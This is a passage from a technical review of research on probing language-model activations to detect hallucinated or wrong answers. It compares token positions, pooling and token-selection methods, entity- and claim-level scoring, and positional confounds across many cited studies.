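When an answer spans several tokens, a probe on its last token detects errors better than one on its first. Orgad and colleagues found that the last token also worked better than the token just before the answer. They describe the token just after the answer as about as good as the last.

On factual questions, the token after the answer works at least as well as the last answer token. It matches or slightly beats it on TriviaQA for all four models, and on Movies it is better by 0.01 or 0.02 every time. A possible reason is that the next token determines whether a name is finished, since "George Bush" might be the whole answer or the start of "George Bush Senior". But the next token is worse on Winobias for all four models, by 0.03 to 0.05, and on NLI it is worse by 0.09 for base Mistral-7B. The last answer token is therefore the safer choice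 if answer extraction might be off by one token.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, seem to find the opposite. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The tasks were question answering, summarising and turning data into text, all with source material supplied. They recomputed the logits behind each token for Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then measured how well simple scores separated the first tokens of the marked passages, the second tokens and so on from all the tokens outside the passages.

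The first token was much the easiest to detect. Entropy and perplexity gave AUROCs close to 0.8 for it in all four models. For later tokens, every score they tried was only slightly above 0.5. (Within individual responses, the results for the first token varied a lot.)

The two studies measure different things, and the most important difference is the signal. Snel and Oh didn't probe activations. Their most effective score was the entropy of the model's prediction for each token,

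H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v that the model could have written at position t. Suppose a model is about to name the inventor of the telephone and is torn between Alexander and Thomas. The entropy is high at that point. Once it has written "Thomas", "Edison" is a very likely continuation, so the entropy drops, even though the answer is now definitely wrong. Entropy measures how open the choice was, and for a name most of the choice is in the first token.

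The model computes its prediction for token t from the activation at token t − 1, so the entropy of the first hallucinated token is computed from the activation just before the hallucination. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, probes did worse at the matching position, the token before the exact answer, than at the last answer token. A probe at "Edison" can use the completed name, which the entropy at "Thomas" can't reflect.

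The labels and comparison groups also differ. Orgad and colleagues label whether a short answer is right, and compare wrong answers with correct ones at the same position. Snel and Oh label whether a token lies inside a marked passage, typically six to eight tokens long, and compare tokens in those passages with every unmarked token, including many words like "of" and "the". The first word of any informative phrase is hard to predict, whether the phrase is true or false, so some of the 0.8 may come from recognising where phrases begin.

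They tested for a general effect of position by checking whether unmarked text shows the same pattern. But they numbered the unmarked tokens from the start of the response, so this control doesn't compare the first word of a false phrase with the first word of a true one, which would be the informative comparison here.

Snel and Oh suggested that activations might make the effect of position even stronger. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) later tested something similar in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained a small neural network on activations from ten places in SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to classify each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a later token. The AUROC was 0.900 for first tokens and 0.716 for later ones. First tokens were therefore easier to detect with activations too, so the choice between entropy and activations can't explain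 the whole disagreement.

The order reverses on their other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.330 for first tokens and 0.460 for later ones. This measure is higher when a smaller share of the flagged tokens are false alarms, so it depends heavily on how common the target is. First tokens made up 2.4% of the test tokens and later ones 26.6%. If a detector caught half of its targets and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else, 20% of its flags would be right for a target as rare as the first tokens, compared with 78% for one as common as the later tokens. The reversal therefore doesn't show that later tokens are easier to detect, and AUROC is the better guide to which group the network separates more cleanly.

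The AUROC of 0.900 measures how well the network ranks the first tokens of hallucinations above all other tokens, including later tokens of the same hallucination. To do well, the network has to recognise where an error begins. A probe on a finished answer doesn't need to do this, because the extractor has already located the answer. The figures also come from a single training run, with 265 first tokens in the test set.

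These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. The best evidence favours using the last token to judge a short answer as a whole. The first token of an error is the natural place to look when the aim is to stop a model as soon as it starts to go wrong, and entropy may be enough to catch the error there.

For long passages, a probe can learn which tokens to rely on during training, without a fixed rule. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trains its entity probe by shifting the weight from every token to the highest-scoring one in each entity. The probe can therefore come to rely on the first token of a name but the last digits of a date.

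### Newer models

The four models in the main experiment date from 2023 and 2024. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to replicating the experiment on later models. It used the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, which are only slightly newer and no larger. The study is about Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and the models answered questions about a supplied passage. The probes read the last token of either the prompt or the answer.

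Singh trained each probe on plain English or plain Hindi and then tested it on Hinglish. That makes six comparisons between the two positions, and the answer token won all six:

| Model | Training language | End of prompt | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | English | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Hindi | 0.939 | 0.991 |
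| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 0.876 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | 0.943 | 0.964 |

The average gain is about 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the older experiment from using the exact answer token instead of the end of the question. The models were prompted to give short, direct answers, so the last token was probably at or near the exact answer in most cases.

Some of these figures are based on very few correct answers. Mistral answered less than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions correctly (at most 22), so its AUROC of 0.991 could easily have been quite different. Llama's results are the most trustworthy because it answered about 24% correctly, and its gains are only 0.026 and 0.010.

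The labels may also be unreliable. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A score below 1% is remarkably low for questions about a passage in the prompt, especially since the same model scored 61% in English. Some answers marked wrong may have been right but too long, or in the wrong language or script. A probe would detect those features more directly at the end of the answer than at the end of the prompt, so its gain in accuracy there might have little to do with whether the answer is true.

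*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) also uses the answer token, without comparing it with other positions. It removes any end marker and closing full stop from each response before running it through the model, so the last token is the final number, the end of an actor's name or the letter of a multiple-choice option. This is a sensible precaution, given how much the AUROC can fall one or two tokens after the answer. It works because the prompts make the models finish with the answer, which an ordinary chat response may not do.

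None of these newer studies compares probe accuracy at the exact answer token with accuracy at the last token of the same long responses, so the size of the gap is still unknown in current models and in models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

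## Choosing a position when the answer is not marked or the text is long

Finding the exact answer token requires an extraction step, and a long biography or legal summary has no single answer to extract. Without a marked answer, a detector can read the activations at the end of the first sentence, combine the activations of all the tokens, learn which tokens to rely on, or score each entity or claim separately. Each option assumes that errors are detectable in the activations it uses, and fails when they aren't.

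### The end of the first sentence

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* cuts each response after its first sentence and probes the last remaining token. A simple program finds the end of the sentence by scanning from left to right for the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal such as 3.14, an abbreviation such as "U.S." or "Dr.", or an initial, as in "G. Smith". This method requires neither the correct answer nor a second model. Later tokens don't change earlier activations, so probing the cut text is equivalent to probing the same token in the full response.

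The method assumes that the model states its answer in the first sentence and that the rest is mostly noise. The paper describes how the model may contradict its answer, drift from the question, or repeat itself. The repetitive response about the Missouri radio station breaks off at the word "of", and a last-token probe reads the activation there. With truncation, the probe instead reads the activation at the end of the opening words, "The Ozark Mountains."

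The researchers tested this on five question-answering datasets. They asked for answers as brief as possible, with a limit of 30 tokens, and trained each probe (a small neural network) on 9,000 responses. These are the average AUROCs over the five datasets, at layers picked by the paper's own rule:

| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.150 |
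| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.834 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.016 |

The layer rule doesn't explain the gain. Picking the layer with the lowest validation loss also takes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.725 to 0.875.

Llama gains much more from truncation than Mistral because it often continues until it hits the 30-token limit. Mistral usually ends its response soon after the first sentence, so its last token is already close to where truncation would put the probe. Without truncation, Mistral's errors look easier to detect than Llama's by 0.128, but with truncation Llama is ahead by 0.007. Someone who compared the models at the last token could easily mistake a difference in response length for a difference in what their activations contain.

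Truncation may help because it removes the noisy text or because it makes the probe read the same kind of token every time, usually a full stop. Reading the last full stop before the limit would help distinguish these explanations, since it would keep the noisy text but hold the type of token constant.

The researchers also measured how well the activations of correct and wrong answers separate into two groups, using the silhouette score (0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation). Truncation raised the score from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA and from 0.012 to 0.261 on PsiLoQA. On HotpotQA the score fell slightly, from −0.0001 to −0.0011, although the paper reports an improvement on every dataset. The Llama probe also gained least on HotpotQA, from 0.781 to 0.829.

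The paper labels each generated answer by comparing it with the reference answer and, if they don't match, asking a language model to judge. It doesn't say whether it repeated this step after truncation, so the labels may describe the full responses. If they do, the response about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood may count as correct because it ends with "yes", although truncation leaves only "No." Such mismatches would make the truncated probe look worse than it is, so the true gain would be larger.

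If the researchers did relabel the truncated text, the two columns of the table use different labels, and some of the gain may come from cleaner labels. Some arithmetic suggests that this can't be the main cause. Suppose that a share a of the responses marked wrong are really correct, a share b of those marked correct are really wrong, and the mislabeled responses are otherwise typical. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

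Bad labels alone would lower 0.875 to 0.725 only if a and b added up to 0.4, which is a lot of mislabeling for answers of at most 30 tokens.

Probing at the first full stop fails when the answer comes later. In "Connecticut has several large cities. Its capital is Hartford," the first sentence ends before the model has named the capital, so a probe there has little more information than one at the end of the question. Models that reason before they answer will routinely produce text like this. The scanner also looks only for full stops, so the scan may run on into unrelated text when a bare answer ends in a line break.

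The paper compares the end of the first sentence only with the last generated token, not with the exact answer token, so readers can't tell how much of the exact answer token's advantage truncation recovers. Truncation also improves most of the paper's sampling scores, so a fair comparison has to apply it to every method.

### Pooling all the tokens

A probe can avoid choosing a token by averaging the activations of the whole response,

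h̄(l) = [h(l,1) + h(l,2) + … + h(l,T)] / T,

and treating the result as a single activation. This works if an error affects many tokens, or affects a few of them strongly enough to show up in the average. A single wrong date in a 400-token response may not. If some feature has the value 5 at the date and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.0125. Its maximum is still 5.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared these two ways of pooling. Their detector first turns every activation into 256 learned features, using the same weights W for each token:

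u(t) = max(0, W h(l,t)).

It then keeps each feature's highest value in the response, and a linear output turns those 256 numbers into a probability. One feature may take its value from a name and another from a date forty tokens later, so the detector can combine evidence from several places.

A proof about training compares taking the maximum over a response's tokens with taking the average. Suppose only s of the T tokens in a wrong response are informative, and the features are exactly zero at the others. The squared gradient, which determines how much the detector learns from that response, is then larger with the maximum by a factor on the order of (T/s)². With 2 informative tokens out of 100, that is about 2,500. Real features won't be exactly zero at all the other tokens, so the proof explains why averaging might do worse but not by how much.

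Their experiments used the same responses and labels for every method. The short answers came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and averaged between 6 and 35 tokens. The long ones were responses to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual text. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, in that order. The short-answer figures are averages over the four datasets. HaMI is a learned selection method, described below, and the table shows its results without its sampling component.

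| Detector | Short answers | LongFact, up to 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.82 / 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Average of learned features | 0.85 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.75 / 0.78 |
| HaMI | 0.82 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.67 / 0.73 |

On short answers, averaging beats the last-token probe in all eight tests on the two smaller models but loses all four on the 70B model. Taking the maximum beats averaging in all twelve tests and the last-token probe in eleven. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* rejects averaging because early tokens can't attend to later ones, citing research on text embeddings. That objection seems too strong for error detection, at least in the smaller models.

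Taking the maximum works well only on the learned features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum over the raw activations instead, it did worse than averaging in nine of the twelve tests. A likely reason is that a high raw activation doesn't necessarily indicate an error, whereas training can produce a learned feature whose high values do.

The gains are larger on long text. The maximum beats the last-token probe by about 0.13 on all three models when responses are limited to 256 tokens, and by between 0.07 and 0.18 when the limit is 1,024. However, the labels for the long responses are questionable. GPT-5 mini judged each response as a whole from its own knowledge, without a reference answer or a web search. When it judged a response hallucinated, the researchers asked again and discarded the response if the second verdict was "factual". At the longer limit, only 69 of the Mistral model's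 training responses and 35 of the 70B model's were labeled as hallucinated, out of 1,000 prompts each. The Mistral responses averaged 922 tokens. It's hard to believe that so few of them contained an error, so the label may cover only responses in which GPT-5 mini noticed an error twice.

If a detector takes each feature's maximum across tokens, a long correct response may score as more suspect than a short wrong one, because each feature has hundreds of chances to reach a high value by accident. If long responses also contain more errors, this length effect would raise the AUROC even though the detector hadn't located any of those errors.

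### Learning which tokens to use

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, train a detector to select which tokens to use. Their method, HaMI, uses multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called "bags", rather than to individual items. Here each response is a bag and its tokens are the items. The method assumes that a wrong response contains a few tokens that indicate an error and that a correct response contains none.

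A small network gives each token a score. HaMI keeps the highest 10% of the scores, rounded down, plus one more. For a 15-token response that means two tokens. It averages them to get a response score S, and training minimises

1 − S(wrong response) + S(correct response),

plus a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. The highest-scoring tokens of correct responses count too, so the network has to learn to lower its scores for words that merely look like errors. In the one pair of responses that the researchers illustrate, the tokens it selects are at or next to the answer. If that is typical, HaMI finds roughly what an extractor would, without a separate step.

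Learned selection has only a small advantage over the last token on short answers. In four tests, covering TriviaQA and SQuAD with two models, it scored between 0.007 and 0.030 higher, or 0.018 on average. But the detectors in these tests almost certainly used repeated sampling as well. The full version of HaMI multiplies each activation by a number that depends on how many sampled answers agree with the one being judged. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token detector reaches 0.890 while HaMI without sampling reaches only 0.854, so it would be very surprising if the last-token detector used plain activations.

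In a comparison without sampling, HaMI also beat Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the last token, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The average margin was 0.023 AUROC, but more than half of the total gain comes from two results with the 70B model, and the other ten average 0.012. Each test set had only about 400 answers, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. The two detectors' networks also have different numbers of layers.

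Fujikawa and Sato ran a stronger test, with several thousand responses in most test sets. On short answers, HaMI without sampling beat their last-token probe in six of the twelve combinations, lost in five and tied in one, for an average gain of 0.003. On LongFact, it beat the probe in all six comparisons, by 0.035 to 0.075. Learning which tokens to use therefore seems worthwhile for long responses but not for responses of a sentence or less, where the last token is never far from the answer.

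HaMI's assumption that correct responses contain no errors fails when a response gives the right answer and then adds something false, as in "Hartford, the largest city in the state". Training then lowers the scores of the false words "largest city". With enough such cases, the detector would learn to ignore real errors.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, pick tokens by the model's uncertainty instead. They take the K highest logits at each position, a(1) to a(K), and compute

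uncertainty(t) = K / [(a(1) + 1) + … + (a(K) + 1)].

High logits count as strong evidence, so they give low uncertainty. The researchers rank the tokens by uncertainty and average the activations of several tokens from the top or bottom of the ranking, sometimes adding the final token. They then train a probe on the result. This method assumes that the tokens that matter have very high or very low uncertainty.

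The paper tests Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a maths dataset. Averaging over selected tokens has a mean AUROC of 0.768 across the nine model-dataset pairs, exactly the same as the final token alone, and comes out ahead in only five of them, though the paper describes it as the best method overall. A probe on a single token chosen by uncertainty does worse, with a mean of 0.724. The paper's conclusion particularly credits high-uncertainty tokens, but the strongest combination it reports on TriviaQA is the five *least* uncertain tokens plus the final one.

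These results also count against the exact answer token, whose probe has a mean AUROC of 0.754. That probe beats the final-token probe on all three datasets with Fanar, loses on all three with Qwen, and loses on two and ties on one with Gemma. Poor answer extraction might explain the loss of 0.076 on maths with Qwen. Responses that ended soon after the answer wouldn't explain it, because we'd then expect little difference between the two positions. Still, these models are newer than the ones Orgad and colleagues used, and the advantage of the answer token doesn't carry over to all of them.

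Selecting uncertain tokens fails when the model is confidently wrong, and Zhou and colleagues show how easily this happens. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was without any context, its highest logit for the first word was 30.6. Adding a false statement to the prompt that "Oliver Trump" had won the election raised it to 45.3, and the model repeated the false name. A method that looks for uncertain tokens would probably skip that name.

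### Scoring every entity or claim

A single score for a two-page biography isn't very useful, because the reader still has to find the error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* scores each token as the model writes it. The score for an entity, such as a name, date or citation, is the highest score among its tokens.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses prompts from LongFact and a new collection ten times as large, which includes requests for biographies, citations and summaries of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marks the entities in each response, searches the web for evidence and labels each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers count the last two as hallucinations. A real but obscure person may therefore count as a hallucination, so the probe could partly learn to recognise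 obscurity.

A human annotator agreed with the model's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, on Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Random labeling mistakes would make the probe's AUROC look too low, but systematic mistakes could make it look too high because the probe can learn the pattern.

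On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable adapters to the language model raises the AUROC to 0.90, but the detector then changes the model and is no longer a probe in the sense used here. Probes trained on long text also work well on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers don't match them on long text. A probe trained on trivia questions is therefore a poor choice for monitoring long reports.

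The 0.87 measures how well the probe ranks marked entities against each other. High scores on the words between entities don't affect this number, but a user would see them as false alarms. The method also depends on errors showing up in entities. "Aspirin makes blood clot more easily" is false, yet it contains no invented name or date. The researchers noticed, however, that the labels and the probe sometimes pick up broader errors, such as a false detail about where an event took place.

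*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) scores individual claims in a response. GPT-4o-mini first splits the response into short statements that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "He" with the person's name in "He is a fellow of the American Academy". A language model then processes each statement separately, and the probe reads a single token. The last token of the statement worked better than the first or the second-to-last.

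The researchers trained the probes on LongFact topics and tested them on biographies, with labels from systems that look up evidence. They reported these AUROCs for Llama models of different sizes:

| Model that the probe reads | Its own text | GPT-4o-mini's text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

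These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.87 for entities or the 0.78 for whole LongFact responses, because each measures a different kind of unit with different labels.

Rewriting each claim as a short statement solves the problem of position because the statement ends where the claim ends. But the probe no longer reads the model's activations from when it wrote the original text. Its task is closer to the one Azaria and Mitchell studied, which is to classify finished statements as true or false. Han and colleagues found that probes on the 8B and 70B models classified the 405B model's claims with AUROCs of 0.767 and 0.773, slightly better than the 0.758 from the 405B model's own activations.

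The method fails if rewriting changes the claim. In the researchers' example, the response says that Alexander Vovin *is* a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the rewritten version says that he *was* one. Both claims are false, but the same change of tense would turn a false statement into a true one if it were about a job that someone had left.

### Position as a shortcut

Errors aren't evenly spread through a long text. If they tend to come late, a detector can do well just by giving later words higher scores. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a serious problem in image captions, where models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture.

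Their baseline scores an object by the position of its first token in the caption, optionally divided by the caption's length, and ignores both the image and the words. They compared it with five white-box detectors, which use a model's attention weights or activations but are not trained probes. On average over six models, position alone had an AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when divided by length, while the five detectors ranged from 0.732 to 0.813. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all five.

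A detector can match the baseline without using position. To test whether detectors use it, the researchers deleted all the sentences before an object and recalculated the object's score. Deletion moves the object to an earlier position but also removes information, so they also tried replacing those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the information but keeps the object in roughly the same position. Comparing the two changes shows how much of the drop in score is due to position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 20% and 67% of the drop for two detectors that compare activations, and 93% and 98% for two that add up attention weights. The detector at 98% adds up a word's attention to earlier words in the caption, and a later word has more of them to attend to.

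The shortcut stops working when the order of the description changes. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and they make more mistakes about the small ones. When Chen and colleagues asked models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, the false objects appeared earlier, and the two attention detectors fell almost to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Something similar could happen in text, since a biography may begin with facts that appear in thousands of sources and end with obscure awards. A trained probe might be even more vulnerable than the detectors in this study, because it is trained to use anything in the activations that predicts the label, including position.

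The easiest control to run is a classifier that sees only the position of each entity or claim, that position divided by the response's length, and the length itself. It should use the same training and test responses as the probe. Adding the probe's score to this classifier shows whether the activations contribute anything beyond position. In Chen and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention detectors added nothing useful, but the other white-box detectors added useful information. For a last-token probe, the position is the length of the response, so a length baseline like the one in *Grounding Probes* is enough. Detectors that pool tokens also need a length baseline.

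Researchers can also compare false entities only with true ones at similar positions. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.87 over all pairs but only 0.70 when both entities come from the same tenth of the response, much of its apparent performance comes from position. Snel and Oh already number the hallucinated passages within each response, so such data wouldn't be hard to produce.

A stricter test would repeat the deletion and replacement experiment on text, with replacement passages of the same length, and recompute the activations each time. It would also include responses to prompts that ask for the most obscure facts first. A probe that detects errors should still work on those responses, even though the errors come near the beginning.

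## What the signal at the answer token consists of

A probe that detects errors at the answer token must be using a difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. Its AUROC doesn't show what that difference is, but the probe's usefulness depends on it. A probe that only recognises hard questions can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question. If a probe mostly recovers the model's output probabilities, the user could read those directly without training a probe.

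### Four possible signals

The signal may reflect question difficulty. The activation at "Hartford" includes information that attention has copied from the question, and models get some kinds of question wrong more often than others. If the probe uses only this information, a probe at the end of the question should do just as well.

The probe could instead detect whether the answer fits the question. "Hartford" is right for Connecticut and wrong for South Carolina, so changing the state in the question should change the score even with the same answer. A probe that detects fit should also rank right answers to a question above wrong ones.

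An answer can also look plausible or implausible by itself. "Thomas Edison invented the telephone" is false whatever the question was, and a garbled name is suspicious in any context. If the probe relies on this plausibility, its score should barely change when a researcher deletes the question.

Finally, the probe could be recovering the model's output probabilities, since the model computes these from its activations too. If so, the probe should do no better than a score based on token probabilities, and combining the two should not improve detection.

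A probe could use all four signals, or different ones for different answers. The experiments can't always separate them. For example, blocking the question removes information about both how difficult it is and whether the answer fits it.

### How much the question reveals

*HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *DRIFT*, measured how well a detector can do with the question alone. It compared a detector trained on activations from the question with one trained on activations from both the question and the answer. The detectors are small transformers with 4 to 30 million weights, so they can learn much more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. Each cell gives the AUROC for the question alone, followed by the AUROC for the question and answer.

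| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| NQ-Open | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.83 |

Including the answer improves error detection in all twelve comparisons, by 0.04 on average and by 0.07 at most. Bhatnagar and colleagues understate this gain when they call it "a marginal improvement" in their introduction. For Qwen on TriviaQA, including the answer cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 12.7% to 6.1%.

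Orgad and colleagues found a larger gain, 0.11 on average, when they moved a probe from the end of the question to the exact answer. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between the two studies. The average gain was 0.07 on the three datasets where their models answered factual questions from memory (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and 0.13 on the other seven. Three of the four datasets in *HALT* also consist of factual questions without supporting text. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, the average gains were 0.06 and about 0.09.

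The models in the two studies are similar in size, so size probably explains little of the difference in results. But the question-only baseline is stronger in *HALT*, because the detector reads every token of the question, while Orgad and colleagues probed only the last token of the prompt.

The question is very informative on factual recall, probably because whether a model knows who played a minor character in a film depends largely on how obscure the film is. The question is less informative when the model has a Wikipedia passage to read. On HotpotQA with context, the end-of-question probe was not far above chance, and the answer token helped much more.

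A high score from the question alone doesn't prove that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to answer, because a classifier that read only the words of the question might also learn that obscure films are difficult. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't include such a classifier among their baselines. They acknowledge that their detector can detect missing knowledge but not reasoning mistakes or falsehoods the model learned from its training data.

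### Choosing among answers to one question

A probe that detected only how difficult a question is would be useless for choosing among several answers to it. On TriviaQA, Math and Winobias, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a random sample, greedy decoding, the most common answer and the probe's pick, in that order.

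| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 63 / 65 / 62 | 36 / 25 / 49 / 60 | 58 / 69 / 62 / 83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64 / 63 / 67 / 71 | 52 / 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 77 / 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58 / 66 / 68 / 68 | 47 / 30 / 62 / 70 | 61 / 73 / 66 / 84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67 / 69 / 71 / 73 | 87 / 89 / 91 / 91 | 74 / 75 / 76 / 83 |

The probe beats a random pick in all twelve cells, by 13 percentage points on average. Question difficulty can't explain this, so the activations must also contain something that separates the answers.

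The probe's advantage over choosing the most common answer is smaller, about 7 points on average. With base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe does slightly worse than both greedy decoding and choosing the most common answer.

Some of the gain on TriviaQA may come from the probe preferring any real answer to a refusal. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct refused to answer in at least half of the samples, the probe's picks were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks. Such a preference would explain part of that gap.

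For some TriviaQA questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct usually gives the same wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. The probe picked the right answer to 53% of these questions, while a random pick was right 15% of the time. In one success that Orgad and colleagues list, the question is which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon.

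A rule that favoured rare answers would also succeed on questions the model usually gets wrong, but it would fail on questions the model usually gets right. On those questions, the probe's picks were right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for random picks. The probe's advantage on mostly wrong questions is much smaller in base Mistral-7B, where it picked the right answer for 27% of them, compared with 20% for random picks.

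These tests can't show whether the probe uses fit, plausibility or output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues didn't try the obvious comparison, which is picking the sample whose answer had the highest token probability. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, gives a hint. On TriviaQA, it comes within 2 points of the probe for both base models, so probabilities might explain most of the gain there. On Winobias, the probe beats greedy decoding by 14 and 11 points for the same models.

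Winobias also limits how much plausibility can explain. The two candidate answers are professions from the same sentence. A rule that used only the profession and the pronoun could follow the gender stereotype or oppose it, but it would fail on the sentences that do the opposite. The Winobias result is therefore the study's best evidence that a probe can detect whether an answer fits its question.

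### Cutting the answer off from the question

Luo and colleagues tried to separate fit from plausibility by interfering with the question after the model had written its answer. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 reasoning models. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

They began by measuring how much the attention from the answer to the question affected the probe. If A(i,j) is the attention that token i pays to token j, and L is the probe's loss on that example, the saliency of the link is

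saliency(i,j) = |A(i,j) · ∂L/∂A(i,j)|.

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the saliency of the links from the question had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that the probe depends on the question for some answers but not others.

The formula allows a less interesting explanation. Writing s for the probe's total w · h + b, and y and p for the label and the predicted probability of an error, the derivative of the loss is

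∂L/∂A(i,j) = (p − y) · ∂s/∂A(i,j).

The factor p − y is the difference between the probe's score and the correct label. For a wrong answer (y = 1), its magnitude is 0.01 if the probe's score is 0.99 and 0.5 if the score is 0.5, so the same attention link would have fifty times the saliency in the uncertain case. Answers that the probe classifies confidently and correctly would therefore have saliency near zero, even if the question influenced all answers equally.

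In their main experiment, attention knockout, Luo and colleagues zero out attention from all later tokens to the exact question tokens in layers 1 to k, where k is the layer the probe reads. In their example, information from "South Carolina" and "capital" in the question can no longer reach the activation at "Columbia". They call a case question-anchored if the knockout changes the probe's predicted label, and answer-anchored if it doesn't. The probe's probabilities shifted a lot in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group, whichever layer the probe read.

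The second experiment, token patching, keeps the answer and replaces the exact question tokens with tokens from a different question. Luo and colleagues did this only for correct answers, so a probe that detects whether the answer fits the question should label the answer wrong after patching. The probe's prediction changed much more often in the question-anchored group. In both groups, patching the exact question tokens changed more predictions than patching random tokens.

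Patching doesn't cleanly separate fit from difficulty. A model tends to answer easy questions correctly, so the original questions, which it answered correctly, were probably easier than average. If the replacements came from the whole dataset, they would usually be harder, and the output of a probe that measured only difficulty would also move towards "wrong".

In the third experiment, Luo and colleagues deleted the question and ran only the response through the model. The probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored cases but remained stable for answer-anchored ones. They concluded that the signal in answer-anchored cases comes from the answer itself.

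That conclusion covers two different kinds of evidence, because many responses repeat the question. "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison" is recognizably false without the original question, and the probe can use the relation between the telephone and Edison, much as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did with finished statements. For a response like "It is Columbia", the probe could only detect whether the answer looks like something the model tends to get right. Testing responses that restate the question separately from those that don't would show which kind of evidence matters more.

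Question-anchored answers were also right more often than those in the other group, and on PopQA they involved more popular entities. When Luo and colleagues asked the models whether they could answer each question with high confidence, the models answered yes more often for the question-anchored group. Luo and colleagues infer that the signal depends on information flowing from the question when a model has learned the relevant fact, and on patterns in the answer when it hasn't.

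### Could one mechanism produce both groups?

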